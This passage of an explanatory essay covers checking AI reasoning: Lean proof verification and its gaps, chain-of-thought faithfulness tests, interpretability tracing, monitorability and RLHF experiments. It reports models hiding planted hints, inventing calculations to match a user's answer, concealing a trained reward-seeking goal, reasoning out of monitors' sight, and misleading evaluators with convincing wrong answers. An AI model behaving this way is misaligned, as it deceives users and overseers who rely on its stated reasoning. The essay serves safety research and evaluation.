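**Compiling the code** is simple in principle but can need a lot of hardware. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own machine, it ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it compiled. Code can also stop compiling when Lean changes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the operators of a small website checked their own 26 Lean files against Buzzard's questions and found that the newest version of Lean broke two of them. They also found thirteen statements on their pages that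 went beyond what the files proved.

Lean code can compile **without proving the theorem as stated**. It may contain the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a claim without proof, or assume an extra axiom. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes one case. Lean had two ways of cutting a piece out of a text, and for extremely large positions one returned nothing while the other returned the whole text. These results gave a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel wasn't at fault, because the proof used an extra axiom that amounts to trusting Lean's compiler. Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms revealed it.

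Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Buzzard recommends a program called comparator. It compares what the code proves with a trusted copy of the statement, and checks that nobody has changed an important definition to make the theorem trivial.

**Bugs in the checker** are rare, but they do occur. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean accepted it because the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. An outdated version of the main independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. De Moura reports that his team produced a fix an hour after someone isolated the problem.

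Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof with several different programs, and a false proof would have to get past all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a proof that one of these kernels, con-leche, can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote that proof under close human supervision. The guarantee still depends on the official kernel, which checked the proof, and on the consistency of ordinary set theory, and the compiler could still have bugs. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to.

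The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a more basic objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He accepts results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", since he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them himself. He is right that most people believe such results on authority, as most mathematicians do with one another's theorems. But anyone with enough computing power can rerun Lean's checks, which isn't possible with an expert's judgment. People still rely on human authority for whether the formal statement matches what they take it to mean.

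### A correct Lean proof of a wrong argument

The Lean proof may not follow the same argument as the paper that comes with it, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. Buzzard's questions do not cover this.

Their simplest example concerns the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1. The claim is that it is never negative when *x* is at least −1. This is true, because

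*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1),

where the square is never negative and *x* + 1 isn't negative for these values of *x*. Bastounis and colleagues wrote a wrong proof of it, which puts the square on the other factor:

*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)².

At *x* = 0, the polynomial equals 1 but this product equals −1. The wrong proof's next step, that both factors are nonnegative, is also false, because *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is below 1. The two errors cancel, as in the amoxicillin calculation. With the wrong factors, correct reasoning about signs would have implied that *p*(*x*) is negative at 0.

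They gave this written proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted. Someone who saw only the written proof and Lean's result would conclude that the written proof was right. In another test, the model replaced a correct proof about matrices with a different correct proof.

The likely cause is that an autoformalisation system typically revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks whether the code proves the statement, not whether it follows the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Scientific American reports that systems from the company Math, Inc. can detect and correct minor errors in papers. This is useful for establishing theorems, but unless the system reports each correction, the errors stay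 in a paper that appears to have been verified.

### The mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that their solutions can "blow up", or develop a singularity, after a group of 10,000 AI agents found one, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI published two versions, a 166-page paper and more than 423,500 lines of Lean code, according to *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean* (Villatoro, 2026).

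Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the Lean proof. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns an operation that undoes differentiation in one fixed direction. The result might vary much more sharply than the original function *F*, so the proof needs to limit how sharply it varies. In the paper, limits on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are enough to limit the first *m* derivatives of the result. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs limits on the first *m* + 5 derivatives of *F* to reach the same kind of conclusion.

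The difference comes from how each version adds up waves. The paper's method goes like this:

1. Break *F* into waves, each with a frequency *k*. If *F* has limits on its first *m* + 4 derivatives, the size of the waves shrinks at least as fast as 1/|*k*|^(*m*+4).
2. Undoing the derivative can multiply a wave by about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by up to |*k*|^*m*. This leaves waves that shrink like 1/|*k*|³.
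3. The waves live in two dimensions, where the number of waves with frequency near |*k*| grows in proportion to |*k*|. The total therefore behaves like the sum of 1/|*k*|², which is finite.

The Lean version uses a general result that leaves 1/|*k*|⁴ instead, which shrinks faster but requires an extra derivative. The paper's shorter route looks correct, since a power of 3 is enough in two dimensions, but Lean checked the longer route.

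The same happened with a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the fluid's velocity near a point, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply the velocity changes, and its proof uses a different argument. Neither bound follows directly from the other.

The theorem is proved, because Lean accepts the formal proof, which uses its own versions of these bounds. But Lean has not certified the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and Reed (2026), in a news report for El-Balad.com, quotes Hansen as saying that both versions may well be valid. Still, a mathematician who uses the paper's Lemma 8.6 elsewhere is relying on something that Lean never checked.

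Villatoro goes further and argues that nobody knows whether the theorem is true, because one conceptual error in the Lean code would invalidate the proof. He is mistaken about the steps, since the kernel checks all of them and would reject any that didn't follow. His concern is fair for the final statement and its definitions, but these are a small part of the code. He read the paper twice, found the ideas convincing, and thought the explanation incomplete in several places, which supports the narrower complaint.

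There is also a dispute about which problem OpenAI solved. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar Millennium Prize, but only through a controversial loophole. Lean can't help with this because it can't check whether the official wording captured what mathematicians wanted to know.

OpenAI hasn't publicly answered the criticism of Lemma 8.6. In its code repository, it describes the Lean files as formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper, which is true of the main theorem but wrong if "results" includes every lemma. The closest thing to a reply from the Lean community is Buzzard's post five weeks later, in which he agrees that readers need to establish exactly what a Lean file proves. Reed quotes Fabian Circelli's worry that formalisation "is trying to replace peer review". It can replace much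 of a referee's work on the theorem, but referees still have to read the paper to check the written argument.

### Can a machine ever translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A textbook author picks a family of equations, one for each natural number *n*, and defines *N* as the smallest *n* whose equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.
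2. If *N* exists, the remark is simple algebra. If every equation has a solution, *N* doesn't exist, so neither does *r*, and the remark has no subject.
3. A faithful translator must translate the remark in the first case and refuse in the second.
4. No program can tell the cases apart for every such family. This would be so even if it had a magic device for predicting whether any ordinary program will ever stop, which is itself impossible to build.
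5. More complicated definitions make the task harder still, without limit.

For the equations *x* + *y* = *n*, *N* doesn't exist, because each equation has a solution, such as *x* = *n* and *y* = 0. But a natural way to translate "the smallest number such that" into Lean uses a function that returns 0 when there is no such number. Lean then takes *N* as 0 and *r* as 1, and accepts the proof without warning.

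The theorem covers only translators that must give a correct verdict on every text, so in practice it rules out less than it seems to. It doesn't rule out a translator that may answer "I can't tell." A cautious translator could also require a proof that *N* exists before using it, and Lean has another function that requires this. Such a translator would reject some legitimate remarks, but a human referee would also want to know why *N* exists. The Navier–Stokes mismatch doesn't depend on an unsolvable problem. The system used five derivatives because its task was to prove the theorem and five were enough.

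AI systems can sometimes spot mismatches when asked to look for them. GPT-6 Astra found the discrepancy in Lemma 8.6 in under four minutes, but the researchers had told it which lemma they were worried about. A Meta project in spring 2026, in which AI models did most of the checking for faithfulness, is a warning against relying on them. Hales lists the project among the milestones of autoformalisation because its system translated large parts of 26 textbooks, but Lean experts soon found serious errors. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book for which Meta had claimed 56% of the target statements and couldn't find a single accurate one.

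A team that wants to certify a written proof should pair each lemma in the paper with a Lean lemma, have AI look for differences between them, and have people check at least the important pairs. This wouldn't show that the paper's argument for a lemma matches the Lean proof, but readers could rely on every lemma, and a wrong argument in the paper would do less damage.

### Checking steps outside mathematics

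Software is the easiest case, since a program already has an exact meaning. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a data compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only the inputs someone tries. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) calls security and policy a "sweet spot" for such work, and adds that Google and Amazon have used formal methods to find bugs for well over a decade, though finding bugs falls short of full verification. Buzzard's question about statements applies here too, because someone has to write down what "correct" means, and code proved to meet the wrong requirement can still do the wrong thing.

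Most arguments also depend on facts that no logical system contains. One can still split them into steps, but the steps need different kinds of checks. The case for doxycycline might look like this:

| Step | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "The notes record a penicillin allergy." | Compare it with the notes, and ask the patient whether the entry is right. |
| "Amoxicillin is a penicillin." | Look it up in a drug reference. |
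| "So this patient should not have amoxicillin." | A program can check this, once someone has written the rule that patients allergic to penicillin should not have penicillins. |
| "Doxycycline treats this infection." | Consult guidelines and, if available, laboratory results. |
| "Nothing rules out doxycycline." | Go through the known contraindications and interactions, and ask about the patient's circumstances. |

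Only the third step is a matter of pure logic, and it is the least likely to be wrong. Splitting the argument is still worthwhile, because a doctor can dispute one step without judging the whole recommendation. A hospital can also give each step to whoever is best placed to check it. Splitting works better when the steps are short and explicit, which developers can encourage in training with methods such as prover-verifier games.

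The last step is the hardest to check because it states that something is absent. Lean can check a complete proof because every assumption the proof uses is in the code or its libraries. But nobody can list everything that might be wrong with a prescription, so a checker may approve all five lines without having the information that the patient is about to fly to Spain.

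## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Even if every statement in the argument for doxycycline passes its check, the doctor still won't know whether the machine recommended it because of the patient's allergy or because of the ward's prescribing habits.

An explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a common definition quoted in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Language models tend to write plausible reasons, meaning ones that readers find convincing, whether or not they used them, so plausibility doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful.

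People who judge reasoning by its plausibility may even focus on the wrong steps. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek and colleagues (2025) made models forget single steps of their own reasoning and checked whether the answers changed. People did not find the steps that most influenced the answers plausible.

Most tests work like this one. Researchers change something and see what happens to the answer.

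### Planting a hint

One popular test introduces an influence on purpose and checks whether the model admits to it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question, and record its answer and chain of thought.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes the answer is C.
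3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint presumably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the new chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of these switches in which the model acknowledged the hint, divided by the total number of switches to the hinted answer. Here are invented counts for 200 questions with four options each:

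| Answer after the hint | Responses | Responses that acknowledge the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 120 | 30 |
| Switched to the hinted answer | 70 | 28 |
| Switched to some other answer | 10 | 2 |

The faithfulness rate is 28 ÷ 70 = 40%. Dividing all 60 acknowledgments by all 200 responses would give 30%, but that figure includes responses the hint didn't change, where there was no influence to acknowledge.

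The last row shows that models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Those ten switches were spread over two unhinted options, or about five for each, so about five of the 70 switches to the hinted option may also have been due to chance. If the model didn't mention the hint in any of those five, it mentioned it in 28 of the other 65, or 43%. Young limited this problem by running the models at their least random setting.

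### How often models admit to a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They suggested a wrong answer or reordered the multiple-choice options, according to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026). The models' answers shifted, but their stated reasoning didn't mention the cause.

Those models answered without the long reasoning that later ones learned to write, so the later models might have been more candid. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out a hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length isn't a sign of openness. Training with rewards for right answers made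 the models somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training instead taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download, on 498 questions. The hints caused 10,276 switches, and the faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted its rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments.

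The choice of judge matters a great deal. Young's main judge was another model, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. As a second measure, a program searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table gives the percentage of switches that each method counted as faithful:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
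|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| An expert professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data attached to the question labels this as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The gap for the professor can arise when a model writes "The professor favours C, but I'll work it out myself" and then argues for C on other grounds. A phrase search counts this as an admission, but a stricter judge doesn't, because the argument claims not to depend on the professor even though the professor's opinion changed the answer. The stricter reading is closer to what faithfulness means, but the looser kind of admission is still useful because the reader learns of an influence worth investigating.

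Models acknowledged hints most often when the hints involved breaking rules and least often when they involved social pressure. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that a system that mentions suspicious information in the notes will mention everything else it uses as reliably.

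It also matters which text the reader sees. Reasoning models write a long working text before a shorter answer, and many users read only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer. In 55.4% of them the model acknowledged the hint only in its working text, in 0.5% only in its answer, in 11.8% in neither, and in the remaining 32% or so in both. A reader who saw only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases, and one who read both texts would have missed it in about an eighth.

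Planted hints are artificial, but similar problems occur without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found models using clearly illogical shortcuts without mentioning them. They then asked the models, in separate conversations, to check their own reasoning for illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a step in all 13 questions where people had confirmed such a shortcut. Arcuschin and colleagues infer that the strongest models are aware of these errors, but Claude also flagged a step in 40 of the 56 other questions, which weakens the evidence for that inference.

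### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

A second kind of test changes the chain of thought itself. If the answer stays the same whatever the text contains, the text probably didn't produce it. Lanham and colleagues did this in four ways with a model of 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts:

- **Cutting it short.** They cut the chain of thought after each sentence and made the model answer immediately.
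- **Adding a mistake.** They replaced one sentence with a version containing an error, let the model continue from there, and asked for its answer.
- **Using filler.** They replaced the whole text with rows of dots.
- **Paraphrasing.** They had a model reword the text without seeing the question.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. In its original chain of thought, the model multiplied the two figures and got the right answer, 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it used its written reasoning on this question.

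The table shows results for four of the eight sets of questions. The reliance scores are roughly the average share of answers that changed when the researchers cut or corrupted the text at different points, so a score of 0 means the text made no difference.

| Questions | Reliance, cutting | Reliance, mistakes | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
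| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easier school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model could already answer the easier science questions without written reasoning, and the reasoning had little effect on its answers. Its algebra answers depended heavily on the reasoning. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly ever improved accuracy.

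Filler text didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of written reasoning didn't come merely from extra time to calculate. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that its exact wording didn't carry hidden useful information. These results are from 2023 and may not hold for newer models.

Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues then tested addition, where they could control the difficulty. Models of the same size relied less on written reasoning for easier sums, and larger models relied on it less for the same kind of sum. Models probably rely less on written steps when they can solve the problem without them.

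A model that uses its reasoning may not use all of it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which corrupting a step stopped affecting the answer once the model was 70% to 85% through its chain of thought. The answer seems to have been settled by then. The paper also cites a finding that training with rewards for correct answers alone lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy.

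These tests measure whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, which is not quite the same as whether that reasoning is faithful. The answer can depend on every sentence even if the text omits the hint that led to them. An accurate text can also have no effect on the answer. If a model identifies amoxicillin as a penicillin before writing this down, deleting the sentence changes nothing, but the sentence may still describe what happened. A model might detect a planted mistake and correct it, leaving its answer unchanged even though it used the text. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning to compare with their results.

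### Changing a stated reason

The third test takes the model at its word. *Position* (2026) describes a version in which researchers change the factors that the chain of thought called decisive, and check whether the decision changes as the reasoning implies. A hospital could run it like this:

1. Find the reasons that the system presented as decisive.
2. Work out what the same reasoning would imply if one of those facts were different.
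3. Change that fact everywhere in the notes, and nothing else.
4. Run the case again several times, and compare the results with the prediction.

Suppose the system writes that amoxicillin would normally be the first choice, but that this patient should have doxycycline because she is allergic to penicillin. If the allergy is removed from her record, the same reasoning implies amoxicillin. A system that chose doxycycline only because the ward usually prescribes it would still recommend it, and so fail the test.

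A decision can also stay the same when the system's explanation is accurate. If the system also cited a laboratory result showing that the bacteria resist amoxicillin, deleting the allergy should make no difference, because the second reason is enough. The hospital would have to remove both reasons to test whether the decision depends on them. Testing every combination of present and absent reasons takes 2ⁿ versions of a case with *n* reasons, which is manageable for three reasons (eight versions) but not for ten (1,024).

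The bigger limitation is that this test covers only the reasons the system states. If a bank's system cites missing collateral, changing the collateral may well change the decision, even if skin colour matters too. To detect that, someone has to suspect skin colour and test it separately. Planted hints can reveal an unstated influence, but only one that the researchers thought of. Looking across many decisions, as Norvig advises, can reveal influences nobody would have thought to plant.

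### How Claude added 36 and 59

All of these tests treat the model as a sealed box. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside one, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They did it in three stages:

1. They trained a second, more readable model to imitate much of the original's internal arithmetic. It was built from 30 million features, many of which become active for a recognisable idea, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.
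2. For a particular prompt, they mapped which features influenced which others and the answer, and removed the weak connections.
3. They suppressed or replaced features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the map predicted.

Claude correctly answered "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced its internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude had used Texas as an intermediate step, though it hadn't written that step down.

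They also asked Claude to add 36 and 59. The map showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, adding roughly 36 to roughly 60 to get about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

When a user asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers traced this conversation too and found the same two paths. Claude's explanation was therefore plausible and arithmetically correct, but false as an account of what it had done. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but learns to do them through a separate part of training that includes no such explanations. People can make a similar mistake when they explain a choice with a theory of what would usually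 cause it.

In another test, Claude had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out in its head. The user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Claude wrote what looked like a calculation of the cosine and gave the result as 0.8. The map showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the supposed calculation changed to match. But when Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, it really did use the square root of 64, and a misleading suggestion didn't change the result. So a model that writes faithful reasoning for a problem it can solve may still invent reasoning for one it can't.

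Tracing can also support a stated reason. Claude read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, explaining that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active before Claude wrote the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. In another case, Claude recommended asking a man with swollen ankles about chest pain and gave a sensible medical rationale, but the researchers couldn't tell from the map whether it had weighed the two likely diagnoses against each other.

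### What tracing can establish

Tracing is best at refuting a particular explanation. In the cosine example, the researchers mapped the backwards calculation, saw the output change when they suppressed parts of it, and saw the written steps follow the user's number. These three findings agree with one another and contradict what Claude wrote.

The method is much weaker at proving that something is absent. In a version of the cosine problem without a suggested answer, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The map showed no real calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't rule out that their method had missed one. They got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those maps covered a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also doesn't explain why the model attended to one part of the prompt rather than another,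 so it can't show why Claude used the user's suggestion.

Tracing a model's internal steps doesn't yet suit long arguments. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that it takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. A doctor's question with several pages of notes would take far more work. The researchers also had a good idea of what they might find before they began these tests, but an auditor may not know what to look for.

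Tracing can find influences that a model does not report. Anthropic researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the flawed scoring systems used in training, and penalised it for mentioning those flaws. It tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly. But one feature connected with the flaws was active in all 100 test conversations, compared with one of 100 similar texts that were not laid out as conversations. One sign of the goal was that the model added an unrequested verse about the poem it had just written. Suppressing features connected with the flaws cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. This case was easier than most because the researchers had created the goal themselves.

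Models' reports about themselves can still be informative. The GPT-4o models that learned to state the weights behind their choices did so with moderate accuracy. However, the researchers checked those reports against the models' choices rather than a map of their internal calculations. Choices can't show which method a model used when different methods give the same answer, just as the answer 95 doesn't show how someone added 36 and 59.

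### Reasoning that is never written down

Checking a chain of thought for hidden reasons doesn't help if the model does the important reasoning without writing it down. This matters particularly to developers because many of them use other AI systems to check models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring only a model's actions and final outputs.

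Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release and measures how hard a mathematics problem they can solve without writing any steps. It rates difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had got beyond about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

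OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links a model's ability to reason without writing to its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Models with lower perplexity after their initial training are better at this, and some changes to a model's internal design also help. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence and wants every leading developer to publish how perplexity relates to this ability in its own models. Developers can't easily give up better text prediction to keep the reasoning visible, because it is one of the main ways they make models more capable.

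A second worry is that a model might write down its reasoning but leave out whatever it has been told to hide. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, especially long ones, and called this good news. But the November study found that training with rewards and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models that were explicitly instructed to do this, so its result doesn't show how often they do it unprompted.

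AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

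Training might reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This helped in three models whose reasoning other training had made less revealing. In models without that problem, it made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning. But reasoning that predicts a model's output may not show what caused it. A chain of thought that cites the allergy and recommends doxycycline predicts the recommendation perfectly, even if the ward's habits produced it.

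### Can unfaithful reasoning still be informative?

Some researchers reply that the hint tests ask too much. A chain of thought may leave out some influences and still contain most of the work, particularly on hard problems. The argument goes like this:

1. A model can do only so much calculation before it has to produce the next piece of text.
2. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.
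3. So on such problems, the text must contain results that the answer depends on, even if it leaves out other influences.
4. Someone who reads the text can therefore learn a good deal about how the model reached its answer, as long as it isn't written in a private code.

Lanham and colleagues' results fit this. Their models relied more on written reasoning as sums got harder, and reasoning improved accuracy most on algebra, where the model also relied on its text most. Paraphrasing the reasoning gave no sign that the models were hiding information in its wording. But this evidence is indirect, since the chains of thought averaged only four sentences and few of the problems required them. A stronger test would plant an influence in problems that a model never solves without writing, and check whether the model could leave that influence out of its stated reasoning.

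Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete but not unfaithful, because no readable text could record everything in a model's internal arithmetic. They tested this in two ways.

Zaman and Srivastava first sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a batch would mention the hint. With a hint from a professor, this chance approached 90% for batches of 16 from one small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for two others. For two subtler kinds of hint, larger batches made little difference in these models. They take the rise with batch size as a sign that the hint often shaped the reasoning even when the model didn't mention it. However, the doctor usually reads only one explanation, and a model that mentions a hint just 10% of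 the time would still do so at least once in 16 attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

Their other test is more informative. They took chains of thought that a model had written after seeing a hint, kept only those that didn't mention it, and attached each one to the original question without the hint. If the hinted answer became more likely, the text must have carried some of the hint's influence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hinted answer normally has a probability of 10%. Adding the hint but keeping the reasoning written without it raises the probability to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Leaving out the hint but using the reasoning written after seeing it raises the probability to 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points.

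With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the reasoning helped produce the answer rather than only justifying it afterward. But in the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, a hint disguised as data attached to the question had a negative indirect effect. The AI judge that looked for mentions of hints missed more than two-thirds of them, but the researchers repeated two of their other comparisons using only texts without any of the hint's wording and reached the same conclusions.

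This shows that a text can matter without naming its source, but a one-sided argument written to suit the professor's answer would produce the same result. The reader could inspect that argument and find its weak points, which is useful to someone who, like Ferrucci, wants reasons to criticise. But she would not learn that the professor's opinion had shaped it.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, sensibly recommend reading chains of thought alongside other safety methods, while accepting that this will miss some misbehaviour and may stop working as models change. By the argument from difficulty, it should work best on long tasks, such as planning a complicated attack on a computer system, where a model may need to write its plan down. It offers less protection as models become able to do more without writing.

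Reading a model's written reasoning gives almost no help in detecting simple influences. A model can copy a ward's usual prescription or mark down an applicant for skin colour without long reasoning, so it can do either without writing it down. To detect these influences, the hospital or bank has to change the facts of the cases and run them again.

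## Training a model to write reasoning that a weaker reader can check

A chain of thought is checkable if a reader less able than its author can tell whether it is right. Checkable reasoning can help someone decide whether an answer is right, even if it leaves out what influenced the answer. Rewarding a model for answers that people approve of is the obvious way to get checkable reasoning, but it can also teach the model to write more of the wrong answers that people approve of.

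### Rewarding what people approve of

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People judge a chatbot's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and the chatbot is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to catch.

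In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether it worked, using tests they could write and run themselves. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the model before and after RLHF, without telling evaluators which version they were seeing.

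For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on data from a website where users compare chatbots. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
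|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. Guessing between two options gives an error rate of 50%, so the evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than chance.

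Before RLHF, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself, for instance by starting with option A and ending with B. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

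In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems with the passage experiments. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could only score arguments on whether they sounded good. The model in training was given passages cut so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the answer. It could hardly learn to answer correctly, and in their rerun it learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time. When they restored the text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

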